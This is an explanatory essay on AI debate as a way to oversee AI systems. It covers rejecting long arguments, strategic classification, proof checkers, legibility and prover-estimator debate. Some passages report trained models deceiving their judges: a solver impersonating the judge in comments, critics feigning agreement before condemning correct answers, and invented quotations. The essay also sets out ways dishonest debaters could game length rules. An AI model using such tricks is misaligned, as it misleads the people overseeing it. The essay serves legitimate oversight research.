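Distrusting complex messages works best when everyone with good news could have told it simply. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) created this situation in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and wanted a receiver to guess as high as possible, while the receiver wanted to guess accurately. The sender could not lie, but could present the number either plainly or as a sum of up to 20 numbers.

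In theory, complicated reports should disappear if receivers are suspicious enough of them. A sender with a 10 will show it plainly, so the remaining complicated reports can contain at most a 9. A sender with a 9 will then want to show it too, and so on down to 2, while a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain from being clear.

In practice, senders used five or fewer numbers less than half of the time. Over the rounds, they increasingly showed high numbers plainly and hid a 1, 2 or 3 in a sum of at least 15 numbers. This was profitable because receivers guessed too high, even after learning the right answer in many earlier rounds. About an eighth of the participants overestimated the numbers behind complicated reports, and a third overestimated their own skill at arithmetic. These receivers would have done better with something like base-rate rejection.

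But the sender could just as easily have presented the number simply, so a complicated report was grounds for suspicion. An honest debater may have no short argument to offer. In the example of 200 arguments, 40 of the honest ones had to be long, however suspicious the judge was. A judge can therefore infer much less from a long argument.

### When copying costs too much

A rule against long arguments is still somewhat useful if dishonest debaters lose more by writing short arguments than they gain by satisfying the judge. Computer scientists study this trade-off as *strategic classification*, in which a decision maker announces a rule and people then spend effort or resources to change how it classifies them.

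*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) works through a simple case in which applicants' true quality is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above zero deserve acceptance. Applicants can exaggerate their quality, at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. Suppose exaggerating by more than one point costs more than acceptance is worth. If the decision maker accepts everyone who appears to be at zero or above, the quarter of applicants whose true quality is between −1 and 0 will exaggerate and get in.

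Alkarmi and colleagues let the decision maker leave doubtful cases undecided. If the decision maker accepts only applicants who appear to be at 1 or above and leaves those who appear to be between −1 and 1 undecided, unqualified applicants, who are below 0, would have to exaggerate by more than one point to get in, which isn't worthwhile. Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 need to exaggerate by at most one point, which is worthwhile, so all qualified applicants get in. The decision maker accepts nobody unqualified but leaves a quarter of the applicants undecided. However, if exaggerating is so easy that even someone at −2 finds it worthwhile to appear to be at 2, no threshold helps, and the decision maker is wrong about half of the applicants. Applicants left undecided in this model get no benefit, unlike debaters who receive half a point for an undecided verdict.

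The main disadvantage of a short argument for a dishonest debater is that the opponent is more likely to find the error. Suppose opponents expose 80% of short false arguments but only 10% of long ones, and 40% of honest debaters need a long argument. If the judge accepts every argument that nobody refutes, honest debaters always win, and dishonest ones write long arguments and win 90% of the time. If the judge rejects every long argument, honest debaters win 60% of the time, and dishonest ones have to write short arguments and win only 20%. Honest debaters' lead in win rate therefore rises from 10 percentage points to 40.

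Once the debaters here have adapted, every long argument that the judge rejects is correct. The rule is still useful because it keeps dishonest debaters from making long arguments, where nobody would catch them. A designer who kept the rule only while audits showed that most long arguments were wrong would therefore abandon it once it had succeeded.

The judge could do slightly better by accepting a random 20% of the long arguments that nobody refutes. A dishonest debater that went back to long arguments would then win 18% of the time, still less than the 20% it wins with short ones. Honest debaters would win 68% of the time instead of 60%.

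These results depend on how well opponents can find errors in short arguments. If opponents expose only 10% of short false arguments, the same share as for long ones, a judge who rejects every long argument lets dishonest debaters win 90% of the time and honest ones 60%. In this example, the rule increases honest debaters' advantage only if opponents expose more than half of the short false arguments.

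That figure may also fall over time. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, criticise earlier work for treating the cost of gaming a rule as fixed, when current decisions affect that cost later. A rule that pushes dishonest debaters into short arguments gives them practice at writing short false arguments, and training rewards those that opponents fail to refute.

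A designer can respond by relying on features that are harder to fake. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, give the example of a social network ranking pages. Likes may predict a page's quality, but they are easy to fake, so a ranking that has to withstand manipulation should give them little weight. Length is also easy to fake when an argument is equally hard to refute at any length. A certificate from a proof checker is much harder to fake, provided someone reads the statement it certifies.

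Milli and colleagues also prove, for a broad class of assumptions about how much effort acceptance takes, that a stricter rule can make the decision maker more accurate only by requiring more effort from people who deserve to be accepted. They call the average effort required of these people the *social burden*. For an honest debater, it would include the work of compressing a long argument, when that is possible.

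### Ways around a length limit

A dishonest debater can also make a complex argument look short by replacing the hard parts with citations. For example, the debater could cut a ninety-page argument that a drug is safe to two pages by claiming that the safe dose follows from three earlier papers. A judge who counts pages would treat the argument as short, although checking it would take as long as before. If the judge also counted the cited pages, many honest arguments would count as long too, because honest debaters also rely on earlier results.

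An attacker can use the limit against an honest debater by demanding more detail. Suppose the judge rejects any unchecked argument longer than 30 pages, and an honest debater has a ten-page argument with 100 steps. The attacker asks the debater to justify each step. If each answer takes half a page, the argument grows to 60 pages and exceeds the limit. If the debater refuses, the attacker can tell the judge that the steps are unjustified.

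It takes even less effort to say that the argument must contain an error somewhere. The judge can't ignore such a claim, because it may be the best an honest debater can do against an obfuscated argument. If the judge already believes most long arguments are wrong, asserting the claim confidently may be enough to get the argument rejected.

Some newer protocols penalise fragile arguments instead of long ones. Li and colleagues say that one of them, prover-estimator debate, avoids obfuscated arguments when a problem divides stably enough into subproblems.

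### Critics that learned to condemn everything

In the July 2026 training run, critics learned to make harsh, general objections, which shows how quickly a debater can learn to assert an error without supporting the claim. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In the shorter version, the critic replied once to the proposed solution and the judge then decided. In the longer version, the proposer could answer the critic, but the critic had the last word.

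After about the first 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then condemn it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers attribute this to the critic always speaking last and being rewarded when the solution was rejected, even if the solution was correct. They suggest penalising critics when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

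Even so, with the weak judge, the proposed solutions became more accurate. Their final accuracy fell between that from training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and that from training on an answer key. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was almost always right at the start. That judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually than the weak judge did.

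How the researchers calculated rewards may help explain why harsh judging did so little damage. They ran eight debates on each question and compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight. If a judge rejects most solutions but still accepts correct ones somewhat more often than wrong ones, the correct ones tend to earn above-average rewards, so training favours them. The overall rejection rate makes little difference until the judge rejects all eight, when the proposer learns nothing from the question.

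A judge who rejected every proposal in a class because most of them are wrong would reach that point immediately. In this run, the judge's excessive scepticism was tolerable only because it still varied with the quality of the solution.

The evidence has several weaknesses besides the single random seed. The researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic, and they did not test which parts of the set-up caused the gain. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the Google DeepMind study, add that Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why the researchers restricted how much the model could reason.

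### What Google DeepMind's debaters learned

The study by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, used harder problems and more capable models. The critic had a modest effect on the solver's peak accuracy. More importantly, it kept accuracy near that peak as training went on, whereas accuracy declined without a critic. A developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid that decline.

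Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers may have little reason to learn obfuscation while simpler tricks like this still work, so the absence of obfuscation from such experiments is weak evidence that it won't appear later.

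With a critic, the solver stopped impersonating other participants but still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out the skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. A critic told to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as one told to make the strongest case against the solver.

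In their account of the project, Kenton and colleagues defend this one-sidedness by comparing the critic to a defence attorney, who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. When they deploy the model, they keep only the solver's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead the solver to give better answers. But they were unhappy that, besides pointing out real mistakes, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against the solver.

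The solver's accuracy collapsed without a limit on the critic's length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. So a rule against long arguments succeeded here, but it applied to the attacker rather than the proposer. It has the same drawback, in that Kenton and colleagues worry a critic who finds a subtle error may not have room to explain it.

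They also tried making solutions easier to check. In a version without a critic, the solver had to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that formatting took effort away from the mathematics. So requiring short steps didn't stop the solver from misleading the judge, although an opponent might have made better use of those steps.

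The evidence that debate reached a higher peak than no debate is fairly solid, but not as strong as the reported probability of 99.87% implies. That figure combines four debate runs with different word limits or prompts and compares them with three runs without a critic. It also treats repeated answers to the same question as independent, which the researchers acknowledge overstates the certainty. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the study didn't test whether debate rewards sound reasoning.

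### Whether more rounds help

A longer debate gives dishonest debaters more room to complicate matters, but it also gives honest ones a chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to respond in under 50 words. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further. With both, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the extra reply didn't help. During the debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own.

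In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied longer debates by simulating training instead of training a model. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then selected whatever scored best with the judge. This *best-of-N* method lets researchers strengthen one side at a time, for example by picking the most convincing of ten solutions while leaving the critiques unselected. It is slow and expensive, since the complete set takes more than 50,000 model calls per question and costs about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater.

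On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. The reply also helped on visual puzzles. In both cases, the improvement was greater than from giving the solver more room to think. But on mathematical proofs written for the Lean proof checker, the reply lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate did. A designer therefore can't assume that another round will always make complicated arguments easier to judge. The main results cover only 28 questions, although 30 randomly chosen questions from the same collections showed similar patterns.

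Selecting the critiques that did the most damage to a solution made almost no difference to accuracy. On this evidence, a critic that never adapts would be nearly as good as one that learns to win. A fixed critic would help a designer who relies on base rates, because the frequency of its false accusations would change only when the solutions changed. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver.

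The methods may disagree because best-of-N can't detect the effect of a model learning a trick on one question and applying it to all the others. It only picks the strongest solution or critique for each question separately. Kenton and colleagues found that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. A fixed critic might cope with the best of ten solutions and still fail against a solver that has learned over thousands of debates what the critic misses.

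Arcadia Alignment's critics also had to write their objections without private reasoning. They often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had become suspicious of them. The trained critics in the July run raised false objections too, but their judge became more inclined to believe them.

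## What the rule costs honest debaters with complex arguments

An honest debater can comply with a rule against long arguments only if the true answer has a short argument, and often it probably doesn't. Barnes and Christiano think there are many questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident but can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked every step.

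A radiologist who has read 50,000 scans can see at a glance that a shadow on the next one is harmless. The radiologist can make the argument to colleagues in one sentence, because they know that kind of shadow too. A judge without medical training would need a definition of it and a reason to believe that such shadows are harmless. The radiologist believes this because of the 50,000 scans, most of which they could no longer describe. An honest argument that replaces this experience with steps a layperson can check will be long.

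With perfect debaters, even an argument too long for anyone to write out could win. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this does not hold for debaters with limited computing power. If an argument depends on every step, the judge can trust it only if the debaters could have found any flaw by searching for it. Such an argument may still be far too long for a person to read, but it may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

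### Honest arguments that look doubtful

The two honest physics arguments from the OpenAI experiments each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and would have had more than 60 in full. Yet the debaters hardly disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches. Their largest disagreement was over a claim that one debater considered about 100% likely and the other 96%.

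If an argument needs all of its 60 steps, and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only about a 9% chance of being correct. A dishonest debater can therefore concede that each step is 96% likely to be right and still claim that the argument is probably wrong. By the same calculation, a careful layperson who checks all 60 steps and ends up 96% sure of each should still think the argument more likely wrong than right, even if every step is right.

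Small differences in confidence are also hard to judge. A scoring rule in these debates rewarded the debater whose probabilities agreed better with the judge's view. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% probability and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater scores slightly better if the claim is true and much worse if it is false, so the honest debater comes out ahead only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim. That is close to the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano say judges often needed.

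Some true answers may have no supporting argument short enough for a judge to check. In the 2025 discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate by reading large amounts of text in two languages without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. The model might identify a phrase as sarcastic from how people use it in millions of other sentences. If the judge reads only one of the languages and can't consult anyone who knows both, the honest argument for the translation consists of those millions of sentences.

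Barnes added that such cases may be fairly rare. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have made their arguments more robust by relying more on independent lines of evidence. On the iceberg question, for example, a debater might have backed up a calculation of forces with a separate argument from energy. Honest arguments may therefore not have to be as fragile as the physics arguments were.

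### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematics has a well-documented case of an honest argument that was too long for its judges. In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls some notorious false claims to have proved this. Buckminster Fuller made one, and the Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang made another around 1990. Hales rebutted Hsiang's work with explicit counterexamples. A judge who went by the base rate would have had good reason to reject the next proof.

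Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced that next proof in August 1998. It combined a long text with extensive computer calculations, and a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. According to Hales, Adams and colleagues' *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found each one essentially correct. They were strongly convinced that the approach worked but couldn't certify the whole proof. The full proof appeared in print anyway, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

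The referees were in much the same position as a judge who samples steps from a very long argument and finds nothing wrong. But a journal can publish a proof and tell readers that nobody has fully checked it, whereas a debate judge usually has to rule for one side.

Frustrated by the delay, Hales announced a project in 2003 to rewrite the proof in a form that a proof checker could verify. A large international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work and about half a million lines of code.

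The checker showed that the conjecture was true, but not that the 1998 proof was correct. The team had formalised a reworked version that divides space in a different way, so Hales and colleagues say they can't assert that the original was free of errors. They corrected hundreds of small errors during the work, and the most significant one they report was in the original proof's most technically demanding step. A standard of rejecting any argument with a wrong step would have let a judge reject the original proof, although its conclusion was true and its authors could repair it. Judges who apply that standard to long arguments will reject many true answers.

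### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker can confirm an argument that its author is unsure of. Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze was not certain one of his proofs was right, because it had so many interacting parts.

The work now takes much less time and human effort than it did for Hales. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days in 2026, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean code and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself.

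Before rejecting a long argument, a debate judge could let the debater submit a machine-checked proof. If the proof is valid, it no longer matters that most such arguments are wrong. A prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, 1908, but those failures would give a judge with a proof checker no reason to doubt a verified proof.

Someone still has to check what the computer has verified. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks that volunteers completed within a day of the proof's release:

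1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid and doesn't exploit a fault in the checker.

Only the first check requires much knowledge of the subject, and the statement is short enough for experts to read carefully. The supposed proof of P ≠ NP whose Coq theorem was just "True" would have failed the third check.

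The fourth check also matters, because Lean itself can have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits found one that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. For the Riemann proof, volunteers ran several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

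A machine-checked proof shows that an answer is true, but the debater's own argument for it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the expression wrongly, but ChatGPT used the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. They also found mismatches between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the accompanying Lean code. A gap between the written argument and the checked proof matters little if the judge only has to decide which answer is true, but it matters if the developer wants to reward sound reasoning or if people will rely on the argument's intermediate results.

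AI can also help settle long arguments by finding their errors. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

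Outside mathematics, a proof checker can help only with the parts of a question that people can state formally. Programmers have used proof checkers to verify a compiler and the core of an operating system, two projects that Hales and colleagues compare with their own. The table shows how much of various debate questions a checker could settle in 2026.

| Question | What a proof checker could settle | What the judge would still have to decide |
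|---|---|---|
| Is this conjecture true? | The whole question, if someone can produce a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the conjecture |
| Does this program do what it should? | Whether it meets a written specification | Whether the specification leaves out anything important |
| What happens to the water level when the ice cube melts? | Whether the answer follows from stated physical laws | Whether those laws and simplifications fit the case |
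| Is this drug safe? | Whether the calculations are right | Whether the trials and the biology support the conclusion |
| Is this translation right? | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

A judge hardly needs a debate about a question that a proof checker can settle. Among honest debaters, base-rate rejection would therefore mostly hurt those arguing about questions like the last three.

### How much accuracy checkable answers cost

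Developers can also train a model from the start to write answers that a weaker system can check. Any drop in the model's accuracy gives a rough idea of how much is lost by insisting on simple arguments.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, at first rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did noticeably worse than they had with the model's solutions from before this training.

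The researchers then tried *checkability training*. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to recognise wrong solutions, and trained the large model both to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and to write wrong solutions that would fool it. After several rounds, the correct solutions were as easy for people to judge as those from before training. But according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% when the researchers rewarded it only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*.

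Kim and Lee suspected that much of the tax arose because one model had to find the answer and make it checkable at the same time. They trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite those solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The table shows their results on 1,024 grade-school problems. Their models were much weaker than OpenAI's.

| Training | Correct answers |
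|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| For correct answers only | 57.0% |
| For correct and checkable answers in one model | 22.3% |
| Separate solver and rewriter | 56.9% |

Separating the two tasks removed almost all of the tax. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the single model might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its solution.

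These results suggest that a debater should work out the answer before looking for a simple argument. But every grade-school problem has a short solution, so the experiments can't show what happens when a true answer has no short argument.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested 12 openly available models on harder questions. They gave weak models increasingly large parts of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. The more accurate of the 12 tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to weak models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception. It was also among the more accurate, at 70%, but its reasoning ranked first.

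Longer reasoning was generally more useful to the weak models, with a correlation of 0.68. A rule against long arguments could therefore lead debaters to leave out steps that a weak judge needs.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and measured what share of the solutions a weak judge rejected were actually wrong. The rest were false rejections. On competition mathematics, this share was much higher for models whose reasoning had ranked as more useful. On logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, it varied by 80 percentage points depending on which model had written the reasoning, but the share of wrong solutions the judge caught varied by only 18 points. On those puzzles, more useful reasoning went with fewer false rejections but didn't help the judge catch more errors.

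On graduate-level science questions, the usefulness of the reasoning made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for length. They think this is because the judges lacked facts they couldn't work out from the reasoning, much as a layperson lacks the radiologist's experience. The judges were very small models, and correlations across 12 models can't show that making reasoning clearer would prevent false rejections.

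### Approving or refusing an inscrutable plan

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. But refusing, he said, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

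Competition makes refusal a bigger disadvantage. Christiano thinks developers can't take things slowly because other developers won't. A company that turns down every plan it can't check may fall behind one that approves them, and its caution then protects fewer people.

Refusing a plan doesn't usually cost its full value, because people may have a second-best plan they can check. Suppose the accelerator design that people can't check would be worth $100 million if it worked, and the best checkable design is worth $80 million. Refusing the first costs at most $20 million. If its failure would leave the owners $1 billion worse off than the checkable design, a judge should accept it only if they are at least about 98% sure the argument for it is right, so a judge who is 95% sure should refuse.

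The case for refusing is strongest when a failure would be catastrophic. People can't reverse such a failure, but they can reconsider a plan they refused once someone finds a simpler argument or a better way of checking it, as Hales's team did for Kepler's conjecture. A judge who approves only plans that people can check may lose most of the complex honest arguments and still be making the right choice.

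Rejecting arguments the judge cannot check is cautious only when those arguments favour taking a risk. If an honest debater argues that a nuclear reactor is unsafe, and the judge rejects the argument because it is too long to check, the reactor goes ahead. To be cautious, the designer has to put the burden of proof on whoever says the risky action is safe, regardless of whose argument is longer. When refusing is also dangerous, as with a vaccine during an epidemic, neither approving nor refusing is a safe default.

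### Finding the false rejections

False rejections will mostly fall on the hardest questions. The more an answer depends on knowledge the judge lacks, the longer an honest argument for it has to be. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training the model only for correct answers made people worse at judging its solutions, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. Hard questions are also where people most need debate, because they can often check easy answers without it.

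Training under the rule could also teach debaters to give worse answers to hard questions. If a true answer with a long argument always loses, a debater that chooses its own answer will get more reward for a false one with a short, plausible argument. It would not have this incentive on easy questions, so a good average score could hide the problem.

To detect these losses, a designer can use questions with known answers that the judge can't see. Debaters argue honestly for the true answers, and the designer counts the claims in each correct argument, including those in any works it cites. The designer then plots the share of correct arguments that the judge rejects against their length. The results might look like this:

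| Claims in the argument | Correct arguments | Rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 11 to 50 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| More than 50 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 52 | 10% |

The rate here is 10% overall but 80% for the longest arguments. There are only 20 of those, so their true rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%, and a designer should deliberately collect more long arguments.

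Some of these rejections have other causes, since a judge may also misunderstand a correct argument or believe a critic's spurious objection. To isolate the rule's effect, the designer can have the judge decide the same debates without the rule and count only the additional rejections. The same plot for wrong arguments would help show whether the rule separates them from correct ones. If the judge rejects 80% of correct long arguments and 85% of wrong ones, the rule hardly distinguishes between them.

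Long honest arguments with known answers used to be scarce, but machine-checked mathematics now provides many. Researchers could have debaters argue in ordinary language about the 29,500 intermediate theorems in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and add false versions by changing a condition. A debater can still make a faulty argument for a true theorem, so researchers would have to check the arguments separately or count how many true answers judges reject instead.

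For less formal reasoning, Jacob Pfau suggested in the 2025 discussion that debaters could argue over whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural, and that depends on mathematical taste. The textbook can then be used to check who was right.

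Even a good test covers only questions that someone has already answered. If the false rejection rate is still rising at the longest arguments in the test, the designer should expect a higher rate on questions that need longer arguments.

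## Rejecting arguments for fragility instead

A proof with a thousand steps and a review of a thousand medical studies may be equally long and equally hard to check, but one wrong step can ruin the proof, while one bad study hardly affects the review. A judge could therefore ask how many errors it would take to overturn a particular argument, rather than how often long arguments have been wrong. If very few errors would overturn it, the argument is fragile and the judge rejects it.

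A *stable argument* is one whose conclusion survives small errors in its supporting claims. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, scientists who combine many studies already run a similar test by leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. A judge can test for stability without any track record, because stability depends on how the argument fits together, not on who wrote it or how similar arguments turned out.

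### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. In earlier protocols, the opponent had to point out the false subclaim, even if nobody could find it. Here the opponent, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The *prover*, who defends an answer, then has to say which of those probabilities are too high or too low.

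The prover starts by stating an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure.
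4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

Suppose the estimator gives a 20% chance that a drug is safe, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 60%, the prover gains 0.4 points. If they imply 10%, the prover loses 0.1 points. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and that verdict replaces the estimator's new figure. The points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round.

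### Why a liar gains nothing on average

Consider an obfuscated argument that comes down to a thousand claims, one of them false, where neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 points if the claim is true and loses 0.999 if the claim is false. Its average gain is:

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

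Saying that 99.9% is too high also gives an average of zero. The prover can average more than zero only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is.

The estimator can give each claim only a small chance of being wrong and still be certain that the conclusion is false. Its probability for a claim can depend on earlier claims, so it can say that if the first 999 are true, the last one must be false. In the OpenAI physics debates, an honest debater who could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong had no way to win, but in prover-estimator debate the estimator doesn't need to say more than that.

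The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which depends on how well the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. If the estimator is good, the prover earns this reward on average only for questions it answers correctly, so lying lowers its total reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. They construct one by looking for ways the prover could tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and adjusting the probabilities until the prover no longer can. Developers couldn't run this procedure because it uses the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The computing power required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the prover has to reach a thousand claims through several small splits.

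The result also assumes that the two debaters know roughly the same things. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, someone asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

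An estimator can lie too. Suppose all thousand claims and the conclusion are true. The estimator can still say that the conclusion is certainly false and give each claim a 99.9% probability of being true, as if one of them were wrong. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the prover can't expose a contradiction. When the judge confirms one of the claims, the prover gains only 0.001 points, because the estimator's probability for that claim was almost exactly right.

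An honest estimator would give the same figures for the obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish a correct argument of this kind from a false one and rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split *ρ-stable* if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the claim by at most ρ times ε. If the points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ each round, an estimator can't gain overall by lying about the main claim. For a claim that depends on a thousand steps, ρ is 1,000. If the stakes grew a thousandfold each round, the prover's reward for an honest answer would be so small in comparison that it would hardly affect training.

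The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. That definition covered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stayed nearly right whatever the earlier subclaims turned out to be. It excluded an estimator that treats the last subclaim as false if the first 999 are true, so it gave no protection against this trick. Three new co-authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The corrected condition is harder for an honest argument to meet.

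### Measuring fragility

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including those three co-authors and Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the attacker shows that the split is too fragile, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the attacker picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. After an agreed number of rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

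In the example, an AI system has written a research paper and defends one of the paper's statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, at least 50 must be correct and support the assumption.

Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of them, or 66, support the assumption. If the assumption fails the test, at most 49 do, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An attacker who checks one of the 66 at random therefore has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false statement. But if the defender says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false statement is enough to change the result. A random check would find it only 2% of the time, and the attacker would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

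| Papers said to support the assumption | Fewest false statements if it fails | Chance that one check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When the defender cites 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

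If the attacker chooses subclaims at random in proportion to their weights, the chance of choosing a false one is at least 1/ρ. The attacker only needs to know how the defender's argument depends on the papers, not which papers are wrong.

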